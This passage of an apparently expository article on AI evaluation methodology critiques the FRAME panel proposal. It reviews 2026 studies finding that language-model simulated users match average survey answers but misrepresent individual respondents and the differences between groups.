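FRAME is so far a proposal without results, and Schwartz and Waters leave the exact formulas for its measures to later work. They also don't explain how FRAME would recruit its panels, what list it would draw people from, or which population a panel would represent. Sponsors could request specialised panels, such as teachers or nurses, to match "the populations and contexts that matter most". But nurses who signed up for paid online tasks may differ from nurses in general.

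The paper argues that testing "across diverse groups and settings at scale" makes it more likely that results will hold elsewhere. Diversity helps with overlap because the panel will include more types of user, but making the panel larger doesn't correct for self-selection.

FRAME would also simulate workplaces instead of observing them, partly to protect confidential data. A nurse working through an online scenario has no patients waiting, so nurses on the panel might check the AI's answers more carefully than nurses do on a ward. Comparing the panel's results with observations from a few real wards would test this. FRAME could address the recruitment problem by publishing each panel's target population, source of members, quotas and refusal rate.

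### Simulated users

FRAME also plans to use its panel data to build simulated users, which are a tempting way to fill gaps in a sample. For example, a developer with no elderly Portuguese-speaking users could ask a language model to play one. In the simplest version, called *silicon sampling*, the model gets a short description of a person and answers a questionnaire as that person.

A simulated population can match the real population's average on every trait and still combine those traits wrongly in individual users. Suppose half of an assistant's users want short answers without jokes and the other half want long answers with jokes. If half of the simulated users want short answers with jokes and the other half want long answers without them, the simulation would match the real figures for both length and jokes, but no simulated user would have the same pair of preferences as a real user.

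Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this problem in two US surveys, with 100 questions from each. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Their *respondent coverage gap* is

$$RCG = \frac{d^{95}_{real \to simulated}}{d^{95}_{real \to real}}$$

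where $d^{95}$ is the 95th percentile of these distances. A value of 1 means that the simulated people cover the real population as well as another sample of real people would. Higher values are worse.

| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real frequencies | 1.16 | 1.25 |
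| Statistical model of links between pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores any connection between one person's answers. The comparison favours the two statistical methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same real people they used in the test. After they corrected the frequencies of the language models' answers, the language models did slightly better than separate draws. Stronger models and more reasoning also helped in some cases, but no setting tested beat the statistical model in the last row.

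#### Differences between groups

For transport, it matters most whether simulated users reproduce the differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real answers for more than 600 groups, defined by traits such as country, age and education. It scored how close each group's simulated answers were to its real ones, and whether the same pairs of groups were similar or different in both sets of data. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median scores were about 0.83 for closeness and 0.06 for the pattern of differences, where 1 is perfect. Training models on Mexican survey data moved their average answers closer to Mexico's but did not improve how they represented differences within Mexico.

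In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that models reproduced overall answers reasonably well but made gaps between groups two to four times too large. For example, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. In a test of which group to target, the models would have picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. Larger models were no better.

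These studies tested survey answers, and conversations with an AI system could be easier or harder to simulate. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated patients matched real patients poorly, which isn't encouraging.

An evaluator can often estimate the overall average from the users in the sample. The sample doesn't show how an unsampled group differs from that average, and simulated users seem especially unreliable for estimating this difference. The difference estimator could correct a poor simulation for groups with real users in the sample, but not for a group with none, because the simulation's errors there are unknown.

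#### Uses that do not depend on accuracy

Simulated users can still help when a mistake would waste some effort but not bias the result. For example, an evaluator may find confusing instructions by piloting a questionnaire or a set of test tasks on simulated users before paying real participants.

Simulated users can also suggest strata. Suppose an assistant fails more often with simulated older users than with younger ones. The evaluator can then stratify by age, sample each group in proportion to its size, and measure the failure rates with real users. If the real rates don't differ by age, the estimate is still unbiased and has lost almost no precision. But leaving out young people because the simulation found no failures among them could bias the estimate.

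Before relying on simulated users, an evaluator can hide the data for a group of real users, simulate that group, and check whether the simulation matches the hidden data better than a simple non-AI baseline does. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the baseline was the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On US attitudes, the language models at best tied with the baseline. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it.
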